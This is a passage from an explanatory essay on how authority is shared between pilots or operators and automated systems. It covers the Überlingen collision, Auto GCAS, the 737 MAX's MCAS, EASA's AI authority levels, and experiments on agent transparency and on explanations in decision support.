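| 50 | TCAS gives a traffic advisory | TCAS gives a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The pilot pushes the nose down as TCAS gives the instruction to climb | TCAS gives the instruction to descend |
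| 34 | | The captain starts to descend |
| 33 | The copilot points out the TCAS instruction, and the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 30 | The pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting faster | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it | |
| 27 | The pilot pushes the nose down again | |
| 22 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
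| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb, and the copilot points this out | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The instructor, in the right-hand seat, was in command of the Tupolev. The copilot who twice pointed out the TCAS instruction sat behind the pilots and had no official duties on the flight.

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed the machine and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Either instruction alone could have kept them apart. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed beneath it with slightly more than the normal 1,000 feet between them. If the Tupolev had climbed instead, the gap would have been larger.

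The two TCAS units had each other's position and planned manoeuvre but no data on what the controller had said, and the controller's radar did not show the TCAS advisories. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was on their left. Only the Tupolev's crew had received both instructions, and the rules did not make clear which one to follow.

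James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, notes that American regulations already gave TCAS priority, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, did not address the question. BFU found the guidance from ICAO, national authorities, airlines and the manufacturer incomplete and partly contradictory. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board nearly collided in very similar circumstances.

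BFU concluded, as quoted by FlightGlobal, that the design of TCAS allows pilots only one procedure after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. ICAO's rules now require pilots to obey the advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilots report the advisory, the controller must not try to change their flight path until the conflict is over.

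The main benefit of this rule is that each crew can count on the other to carry out its half of a paired manoeuvre. The rule doesn't assume that TCAS has better judgment than a controller. TCAS only advises, and a pilot still moves the controls, but the crew's part in the decision is now limited to checking that the manoeuvre is safe. Crews do not always comply. In 2013, Swiss investigators reported on an incident in which one crew at first followed its advisory, then went back to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically while about a kilometre apart horizontally.

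The BFU investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. It listed two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. The underlying causes were the contradictory rules and the practices of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, which for years had let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide drew the widest criticism and accepted that it had not run its training and safety management properly. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller, whom he blamed for it. Three years later, a Swiss court looked at the organisation's role and convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

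### A machine that waits until the last moment

A distracted, disoriented or unconscious pilot can fly a sound fighter into the ground. Such accidents cause 75% of F-16 deaths, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory, NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, spent nearly three decades on research for the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which is designed to prevent these crashes, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

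The system continually compares the aircraft's position and motion with a stored map of the terrain and calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the system rolled it upright and pulled up hard. It intervenes only when that path would barely clear the ground. It then carries out the manoeuvre, known as a fly-up, and returns control to the pilot.

A simplified calculation shows how late this can be. Over flat ground, the height lost in a recovery is roughly

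(v × sin γ × t) + (v² / a) × (1 − cos γ)

where v is the speed, γ the angle of the dive, t the time needed to roll upright and a the net acceleration of the pull-up. Take a dive at 250 metres per second and 30 degrees, one second to roll, and a pull-up of five times the force of gravity, which leaves a net acceleration of about 39 metres per second squared. The aircraft loses 125 metres while rolling and about 214 while pulling up. The system therefore has to act about 340 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin, or some 2.7 seconds before impact.

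A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to come 250 metres higher than an automatic pull-up. Fighter pilots often dive through such heights deliberately and pull out in time, so many of the warnings would be false alarms. Automatic action can wait until almost any pilot who was going to pull up would have done so, which greatly reduces the number of real disagreements between pilot and machine. In those that remain, the pilot prevails, because the system acts without pilot input but can be overridden, as Defence Blog explains.

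AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Any such count depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the system, but sometimes that judgment is easy. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes the fourth confirmed save, in which the pilot could not have recovered the aircraft. The count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it is not a success rate. AFRL's statement that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents is an estimate of its potential.

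Pilots had good grounds for trusting the system before it entered service. Air Combat Command reports that it made 1,670 fly-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. If these were independent trials under realistic conditions, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.2%. But test crews choose their dives, and pilots in service also care about needless fly-ups, which could spoil an attack or expose them to enemy fire. The commander of the squadron that tested the system told Air Force Reserve Command that it could have saved two men who died in a 2001 crash. This shows the testers' confidence, but it is little evidence of how ordinary pilots would react to an unwanted fly-up.

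The F-16's head-up display can also signal an approaching fly-up with two chevrons that move together. A conscious pilot can use them to judge how much room is left, pull up before the machine does and avoid being surprised. The fly-up doesn't depend on the chevrons, so it also works when the pilot is unconscious. Researchers could measure the chevrons' benefit by having pilots fly with and without them, then comparing how well the pilots predict fly-ups and how often they override one they need. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, similarly recommends measuring how closely trust matches a system's abilities, since more trust isn't always better.

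Under the rule of proportion, the people who built and approved the system would bear most of the responsibility if an error in the terrain map made a fly-up go wrong.

### The software missing from the manual

The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also acted without the crew's approval. It moved the stabiliser, the horizontal tail surface that sets the aircraft's pitch, to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

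On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 soon after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators found nine contributing factors (AIN, 2019). Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had included information about MCAS, according to their report, as quoted in The Phnom Penh Post. The investigators told victims' families that this made it harder for crews to respond (The Jakarta Post, 2019). They added that a faulty indicator had hidden an earlier problem with the sensor, so the crew could not report it to maintenance staff.

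MCAS stopped when pilots used the trim switches on the control column, but started again five seconds after they let go. Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as "major", well short of catastrophic. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing therefore did not test repeated false activations in the simulator, or the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement that MCAS could command at low speed. Following guidance from the US regulator, Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued seven recommendations after examining such assumptions and the effect of simultaneous alerts on pilots.

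Formally, the pilots could override MCAS, since two switches in the cockpit cut off electrical power to the stabiliser. A different crew had used them the previous day, when the same aircraft had the same fault, and landed safely. A crew could therefore cope without having heard of MCAS, but Boeing was relying on every crew to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while several alerts went off at once. In the terms used earlier, these pilots had authority over MCAS but little dependable control.

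After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines about the fault and how to respond, but this did not prevent a second crash in March 2019. An Ethiopian Airlines crew facing the same fault used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots now also learn about MCAS in training.

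The Lion Air investigators attributed the crash to nine factors involving Boeing, the regulator, the airline's maintenance and the crew. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* cites one investigator's remark that all nine had to coincide for the crash to happen. This makes the causes hard to rank, but Boeing bears more responsibility than the pilots because it had far more opportunity to find the flaw. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the US regulator about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

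### What crews need to know, and when

Before a flight, pilots can learn what a system can do, what triggers it, how to stop it, and whether the system or the crew prevails when they conflict. During the flight, they can learn what it is doing at that moment. Good information of one kind does not make up for a lack of the other.

At Überlingen, the TCAS instruction was clear and came 36 seconds before impact. The crew needed a rule they had learned and practised beforehand, which a better alert could not have supplied. On the Lion Air flight, a light labelled "MCAS active" might have helped, but only if the pilots had known what MCAS was. Auto GCAS pilots, by contrast, learn in advance what the system will do, so they need very little from it during the dive. In general, the less time pilots have to react, the more they need to be told before take-off.

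Midwood accepts that a machine may act without asking in an emergency that leaves too little time for a response, provided the action is authorised beforehand, certified, limited in scope, clearly announced and open to later audit. Auto GCAS easily meets most of these conditions. It deals with one danger, uses one type of manoeuvre, takes control for a few seconds and gives it back. Pilots who fly with it have in effect decided beforehand to let it take control when they may be unable to make that decision in flight.

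MCAS's designers also meant its authority to be narrow. It was supposed to act only in rare conditions and make a limited correction. But a false sensor reading triggered it in ordinary flight, and it repeated the correction until the pilots lost control. A test of whether a machine's authority is narrow should therefore consider what the machine can do with bad data over several minutes, as well as its intended purpose.

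Extending this kind of authority to other emergencies will be harder. Midwood imagines a fighter that estimates the pilot's condition from physiological signals and takes over some tasks if the pilot is overloaded. These signals are harder to interpret than the recorded height of a mountain, because a fast heartbeat can have several causes. Midwood warns that an abrupt takeover could startle pilots and make them less willing to rely on the system later, while a system that always waits for confirmation would be of little use if the pilot passed out. Midwood proposes matching the response to the evidence, from continued monitoring when the signs are weak to a task transfer or an authorised emergency mode when they are strong and the danger is severe. Midwood presents this as a hypothesis for researchers to test, first in simulators.

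### How EASA grades authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a scale for AI in aviation. It builds on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues and also considers how much authority the human user keeps. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other team member's approval. The table follows Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024.

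| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | Predicting or organising incoming data |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user decide | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Landing automatically while the pilot can still abort |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot |
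| 3A, safeguarded automation | Makes and carries out decisions, with a person able to override some of them | Limited, after an alert | A drone fleet whose operator can end one drone's flight |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Makes and carries out decisions with no user involved | None | |

At level 2B, the virtual co-pilot can also renegotiate the division of work during the flight, so it comes closest to a human-machine team. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) adds a level 0 for AI that processes information in the background with no link to a decision.

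Issue 02 gives detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03, which also covers level 3, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The concept papers are non-binding guidance. EASA began writing rules in November 2025 with proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. These cover levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September.

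The scale would not have classified the three older systems, because they follow rules that programmers wrote, and Issue 02 covers machine learning. Applying it to them anyway shows that a level may not reflect how much control the crew has in practice. TCAS would be at level 1B, with full authority for the crew, because it only recommends a manoeuvre, but ICAO's rule leaves the crew almost no choice. The original MCAS might have been classified as level 2 because pilots could cut it off, although they did not know it existed. EASA addresses this problem in its requirements for explanations, training and alerts, so a level is informative only alongside them.

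A more serious difficulty is that at level 2B the user gives up part of the authority but, under Issue 02, remains accountable for the operation. EASA justifies this on the grounds that the user can still intervene in every action. That is reasonable when a pilot has time to notice and correct an error, but the Lion Air crew could also intervene, and their aircraft still crashed. EASA is more careful in its 2026 paper, where it states that placing a human in the loop is not enough and tells regulators to ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A designer who cannot show that the role is realistic should not be able to pass responsibility to the pilot by labelling the system 2B.

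EASA accepts that transferring authority at level 3 will require accountability to be reconsidered. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposed Issue 03 describes two substitutes for continuous supervision. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, so this safeguard fails if the system does not detect its own error. Under delegated oversight, a separate machine replaces the human supervisor. It may react faster than a person, but no person has final authority during the flight, and human authority is limited to the decisions people made when they designed and approved both machines.

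Requiring a human to make every decision would avoid this problem, but it would also rule out a civilian version of Auto GCAS, which would be a mistake. The requirement is easier to defend for systems like the virtual co-pilot, because nobody can list in advance every decision such a system might make.

For now, EASA limits both the authority of machine learning systems and the harm they could cause by failing. Under Issue 02, it will initially not accept machine learning in components that need either of the two highest levels of software assurance, which are for failures that could destroy an aircraft or kill people on board. According to the blog post, the proposed Issue 03 would let a system meet a standard one level lower if it makes flying safer overall, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. This would remove a bias against life-saving systems, because certification has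 traditionally been based on the harm a system could cause by failing, without considering the accidents it prevents.

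## What a transparent machine discloses and what operators do with it

Engineers use "transparency" for displays of a machine's reasoning and for knowledge of its design and testing. Some also use it for a machine so unobtrusive that its user forgets it is there. A system can be transparent in any one of these senses without the others. For example, a display of MCAS's reasoning would have meant little to the Lion Air pilots, who did not know that MCAS existed.

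### Into the machine, through it and behind it

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes seeing through automation, which requires designers to make it invisible, from seeing into it, which requires them to make it apparent. The drone's operator sees through the automation if the camera picture is so clear, and the controls so quick, that flying the drone feels like being in the valley. The operator sees into it if the display shows what the software is doing, why, and what it will do next.

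The choice between them can depend on the conditions. A firefighter who steers a robot by camera sees the room through it until smoke blocks the view. Verhagen's *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026) describes a system in which the robot instead proposes its next destination, explains the choice and drives there by itself. The firefighter loses the feeling of being in the room but can judge the robot's plan.

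Operators have to learn a system's history from sources other than its display. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues want users to know where the training data came from, how varied it is and how recent, and suggest putting this in release notes. If developers trained the drone's radar classifier on recordings from flat desert, an operator in the mountains has good reason to doubt it, even though nothing on the screen looks wrong. Holder and colleagues add that trainers often demonstrate a product on data perfected for the demonstration, and recommend using real data from the site and letting users see the system perform badly before they depend on it.

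Most experiments concern seeing into the machine, and the rest of this section does too.

### The levels of disclosure

The most widely tested account of what a machine should disclose comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) builds on Endsley's theory that people perceive a situation, then understand it, then project what will happen next. Its model has a level of disclosure to support each step. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, aims and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasons and constraints behind them, and level 3 covers forecasts, including how uncertain they are. The table applies the model to the drone, with invented messages.

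| Level | What the display adds | What the operator can now decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1, aims and actions | "Radar ahead. Proposed detour: east. Fuel 60%." | Whether the route conflicts with orders or with known traffic |
| 2, reasons | "Shortest detour that avoids the radar and keeps the fuel reserve. Constraints: radar, terrain, fuel." | Whether to add, correct or drop a constraint and ask for a new plan |
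| 3, forecasts | "Arrival at the bridge 14:20 with 25% fuel. Detection unlikely." | Whether the photographs are worth the delay and the risk |
| 3, uncertainty | "Radar range between 20 and 35 km. Weather report three hours old." | Whether to widen the margin, wait for better data or turn back |

At level 1, an operator who has heard about the helicopter can see that the route enters the same valley, but can't tell whether the software has allowed for this. The list of constraints at level 2 shows that it hasn't, because air traffic isn't on it. The operator can then correct the software's premises as well as accept or refuse its conclusion, and so has a larger part in the decision. Still, none of the levels requires the software to reveal routes it never considered.

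A machine can disclose some levels without the others. Chen and colleagues note that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Disclosing reasons assumes that the displayed reasons produced the plan, which is doubtful for language models.

Forecasts are hard to display well. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks slight, but expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, it looks like a fivefold improvement. People also tend to take more risks when a choice appears to be between losses. Chen and colleagues therefore advise military designers to show the chance of success, not the chance of failure. The advice is reasonable, but it means the designer's wording can influence whether the operator continues.

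People may also take on more moral responsibility when a machine explains the potential consequences, as Verhagen's research on morally sensitive tasks suggests. This is welcome if they have time to change the outcome, but otherwise the forecast burdens them without giving them any more control.

Chen and colleagues judge a display by whether people accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Rejecting a correct recommendation wastes the machine's help, and accepting an incorrect one is misuse. Counting rejections would miss another outcome they list, in which the operator rightly rejects the machine's plan but replaces it with another bad one. For example, a drone operator might avoid the helicopter by turning west into the range of a second radar.

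### What happened when researchers varied the level

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each student completed eight missions at each of three levels of disclosure. In three of the eight missions at each level, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

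The lowest level showed only the plan. The middle level added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage, and the highest added the plan's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara (2017) reports in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* that participants accepted 87% of the correct plans when they saw reasons, up from about 76% with the plan alone. When they also saw the uncertainties, they accepted 89%, which was not a reliable difference. Each participant saw five correct plans at each level, so two percentage points is one more correct acceptance for every ten participants.

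Correct rejections are more informative than correct acceptances, because someone who accepted every plan would score 100% on correct acceptances. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) report in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that participants were best at both accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones when they had all the information. Neither workload nor response time increased.

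This is good evidence that disclosure can improve decisions, but the task was well suited to disclosure. The recommendations failed because the agent had not considered facts that participants could find, and a list of what the agent considered is most useful in that situation. Participants also had good reason to check, since more than a third of the recommendations were wrong. An operator whose software errs once in several hundred recommendations might stop reading the reasons long before an error appeared.

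Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new display that started with reasons, then added forecasts and finally uncertainty. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that participants again performed best with everything on display and that their workload did not rise, but that this time they took longer to respond. Bhaskara notes that an early report of the results gave no significance tests for the accuracy scores, and that participants rated the display as less usable once it included uncertainty. Participants may have responded more slowly simply because they were reading what was on the screen. The delay matters little when planning the defence of a base, but there would be no time for it in Inagaki's rejected take-off.

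Another experiment used a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of what the robot was doing. They understood its reasoning better, and predicted its actions better, when the display included forecasts than when it gave reasons without forecasts. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. The differences were modest, with the choice of display accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in understanding.

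The least encouraging results come from experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy. Participants also watched for threats and answered messages from headquarters. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as "Dense Fog", and some saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. In the first experiment, participants knew little about the alternative route. Seeing the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices without adding to their workload. But participants who also saw the age of the report were about as complacent as those who saw no reason.

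An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret because the fog may have lifted or thickened since. The extra detail therefore raised a question that participants could not answer. Its ambiguity may have been more of a problem than the amount of information, and a forecast that the fog would last until noon might have helped.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and reasons no longer helped overall. Reasons appeared to harm the decisions of people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency more than those of other participants. This may be because a ready-made reason discouraged complacency-prone people from comparing the routes themselves. Bhaskara also reports that seeing a reason only marginally increased correct decisions in one of the convoy experiments.

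### Seventeen studies together

Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for a pattern across such experiments. They searched three databases, covering 2000 to January 2021, and found 1,714 records, of which 17 studies met their criteria. The oldest of these studies dated from 2014, and about half concerned military work. They grouped the studies by what the person had to do.

| The person's task | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
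|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the machine's proposals | 6 | Mostly better at judging proposals, with mixed response times | One study, with results that differed by measure | No change |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower |
| Only monitor | 6 | Hardly measured | Mixed | Mixed |

The benefits of disclosure are clearest where people have something to decide, which makes sense because it can only improve a choice that someone is making. The evidence is therefore thinnest for pure monitoring, where people are most likely to lose awareness and most need help.

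Experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators suggest that where information appears also matters. When displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned, operators responded faster, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. In another experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant and separate screens showed what it was doing. These screens did not improve operators' awareness or reduce their workload, and operators detected fewer deviations and verified less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the screens drew attention away from the plant, which operators had to watch as well as the agent.

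In another study, airline pilots checked proposed diversions to alternative airports. They made fewer checks of their own when the display disclosed more. Perhaps the display already gave them the information they needed, or perhaps a well-presented reason made checking feel unnecessary. Researchers can't tell which from the number of checks alone. They would have to plant bad diversions and see how many the pilots caught with each display.

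Van de Merwe and colleagues acknowledge limits in their review. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without expertise in the work. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and only five studies measured awareness, workload and performance together. One study found better awareness when it tested people's knowledge of the situation but not when it asked them to rate their own awareness. Such ratings may measure confidence instead. Statistical reporting varied so much that the reviewers could not calculate an overall effect. Their conclusion that disclosure helps without adding workload is a fair reading of the trend, but it depends on good display design.

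### Trust from reliability and trust from transparency

In the first convoy experiment, participants reported more trust under the conditions where they chose worse routes. This weakens the argument that a transparent display is good because users trust it. Chen and colleagues had already cautioned that disclosure should lower trust in an unreliable machine.

The source of the trust also matters. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a simulated drone swarm. Trust based mainly on the swarm's reliability led people to rely on it more and reject fewer of its recommendations overall, while trust based on transparency led to more correct rejections, which improved performance.

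If the drone's route software is right 95 times out of 100, an operator who trusts it because of this record has the same grounds for accepting all 100 routes, including the five bad ones. An operator who trusts it because its reasons usually make sense can reject a route when they don't. The operator needs both the record and the reasons, because a persuasive reason from software with a poor record deserves little weight.

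In an experiment by Eloy and colleagues, 38 students worked in pairs with an agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. The agent's reliability and transparency both affected how much the students trusted it, and its explanations did not make the work more mentally demanding. The students in a pair also trusted each other less when the agent communicated less. A designer who cuts a machine's messages to demand less of operators' attention may therefore weaken trust between the people on the team.

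### When disclosure becomes too much

The experiments do not establish a maximum number of messages, and researchers have recently moved towards asking what people need for a particular task. Verhagen argues that these needs depend on how autonomous the machine is and how closely the person and the machine depend on each other. In simulations, Verhagen found that this mutual dependence changes how transparency and explanations affect the team. If so, a display that helps an operator who plans routes jointly with the software may distract one who only needs to know when to take over.

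Midwood warns that indiscriminate disclosure can add workload, and suggests that a recommendation, its rationale, and the system's confidence and next action may be more useful to a pilot in combat than an exhaustive explanation. Midwood also wants the display to distinguish between what the system has inferred, what it recommends, what the pilot has authorised and what the aircraft is carrying out. These are proposals for researchers to test, but the last one matters because a pilot who mistakes a recommendation for an action already under way may not intervene.

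Designers can also have some information disclosed before or after the action. Eloy and colleagues cite Miller's view that a machine should disclose only what is quick to absorb during the action, and that complex explanations are better left for a review afterwards. The drone operator should learn the age of the terrain data in the briefing, but be shown any sudden loss of confidence in the radar's position on the screen. The risk is that the briefing becomes an excuse for holding operators responsible for details they had no realistic chance of recalling.

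### The machine's view of the operator

Some researchers want transparency in both directions, because teammates need to understand each other. The psychologist Joseph Lyons proposed that a robot and its operator should share an understanding of who is doing which task and of the operator's mental and physical state. In the drone team, the software might infer from the operator's repeated glances at the western valley that they intend to go west, or from a string of missed messages that they are overloaded.

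The infantry robot's display was an early step in this direction. It showed the robot's estimate of what its human teammates were doing, so they could notice if it was wrong. They couldn't correct the mistake through the display, but Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues planned to add controls for human input. The researchers have also extended the original model so that people and machines exchange goals, reasons and forecasts throughout a mission.

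Other researchers are trying to measure operators' trust more directly, from brain activity. Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, recorded brain activity from ten students, using 62 electrodes on each. The students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed objects with either 90% or 30% accuracy, and moved a slider whenever their trust changed. Measures of how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together appeared to track trust better than signal strength did. The researchers built a separate model for each student, so the method would need calibrating for every new operator.

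Bales and colleagues hope that a machine with such estimates could determine when to communicate its intentions or clarify its behaviour. Eloy and colleagues are working towards a system that adjusts trust in real time. Such a system would support the operator's judgment if it responded to doubts by checking its own premises or disclosing a weakness, but it would remove a check on its own errors if it responded with more reassuring words. A sensible test would be whether operators reject more bad recommendations, regardless of how much they trust the system.

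A machine can also take over based on information about its operator. In Lyons's model, a robot that senses fatigue or distress can raise an alert, recommend more automation or assume control if the person's limitations threaten safety. This use of transparency differs from the usual one, which is to help people keep control of machines.

A detector of pilot overload could seem accurate and still give mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot is overloaded for 20 minutes in every 1,000, and that a detector catches 90% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. It would raise correct alarms in 18 minutes and false ones in 49, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if an alarm only hid a few minor messages, but it would be a poor basis for taking the controls from the pilot.

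Midwood proposes separating the estimate of the pilot's condition from the authority to act on it. One component would provide the estimate, its confidence in that estimate and the circumstances that would make it invalid, but could not command the aircraft. A second component would weigh the estimate against the mission and the state of the aircraft, and could act only within limits that people had authorised beforehand. This would make it easier to trace a mistaken takeover to the sensor, the rule or whoever approved the rule.

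It doesn't settle who else may see the data. Midwood notes that military pilots may already avoid health care for fear of losing their flying status, and proposes studying whether they would accept monitoring more readily if the air force kept it strictly apart from medical and administrative decisions. The same separation matters after an accident, because a recording that shows a pilot's eyes resting on a warning for half a second proves that the warning was in view, but not that the pilot had time to understand it.

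## Do explanations change who makes the decision?

The displays in the drone and convoy experiments showed plans, reasons and forecasts to people directing vehicles. An explanation is narrower, because it is a stated or displayed reason for one output. For example, a hospital system that reads chest X-rays might report pneumonia and shade the part of the image that most influenced that result. The doctor still signs the diagnosis, but may or may not have had a real part in making it.

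Designers hope that the doctor will use the shading to check the diagnosis. If the shading falls on a shoulder bone, the doctor can reject the diagnosis. This works only if the explanation looks different when the output is wrong, and if the doctor makes the effort to look and knows enough to notice the difference. The doctor then has to find the right diagnosis.

According to a rival account, explanations mainly persuade. Almost any reason makes an output seem well thought out, so people accept more outputs, right and wrong alike. A doctor persuaded in this way has a smaller part in the decision than one who saw only the diagnosis, yet the hospital will have a record that the doctor had the reasons on screen.

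Whether explanations help people check the machine's outputs or persuade people to accept them, people agree with the machine more often when it is right. They should accept wrong outputs less often if explanations work as a check and more often if explanations persuade. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a pilot in which the advice was always correct, so its results can't distinguish between the two accounts.

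### Counting good and bad reliance

People rely on a system appropriately when they avoid both over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Suppose two doctors look at the same 100 X-rays and answer yes or no to pneumonia, with advice from a system that is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | 76 | 62 |
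| Rejects correct advice (under-reliance) | 4 | 18 |
| Follows wrong advice (over-reliance) | 4 | 18 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 16 | 2 |
| Agreement with the system | 80% | 80% |
| Correct final answers | 92 | 64 |

Both doctors agree with the system 80 times. Doctor A catches most of its errors and does better than the system would alone. Doctor B misses nearly all of its errors, overrules it mostly when it is right, and would do better by always agreeing with it. We can't distinguish the two doctors by their agreement rates, which is a further reason to doubt the 95% agreement that Nolla's acne pilot requires for advancing.

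Even the full table doesn't show whether the system misled Doctor A, who might have made the same four mistakes without any advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance, and 20 of them addressed this problem by asking for a first answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then calculate how often people switch when they were wrong and the machine is right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the machine is wrong. Only about half of the 22 studies reported these rates. Many also asked participants how much they trusted the system, but people can trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

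### Crowd workers and clinicians

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies in favour of explanations had paired people with much more accurate machines. In one of these studies, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% when they saw the machine's answers and explanations. The machine alone reached 87%, so letting it decide without people would have been more accurate.

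Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the machine did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions like those set for US law school applicants. The machine was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the machine's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases in the review. Everyone learned after each item whether they had been right. People judging reviews could earn an extra bonus only by beating the machine.

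On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. They scored 89% when they saw the machine's answer and confidence, which was better than people or the machine achieved alone, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. On none of the tasks did any explanation improve accuracy significantly over showing the answer and confidence, even when a person had written it. The overall difference was small, but explaining the machine's answer tended to help when the answer was right and, on the beer reviews and logic questions, made people less accurate when it was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the machine's mistakes there.

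The machine's confidence was also a hard baseline to improve on, because seven of its eight errors in each set of 50 reviews were among the 25 it was least confident about. The researchers used this to build a display that highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever confidence was low. Participants agreed less with the doubtful answers, but their final accuracy didn't significantly improve. One difficulty is that 18 of those 25 answers were right, so someone who rejected them all would have introduced more errors than they corrected.

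Crowd workers have little training and little at stake. Between April 2022 and January 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They did two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

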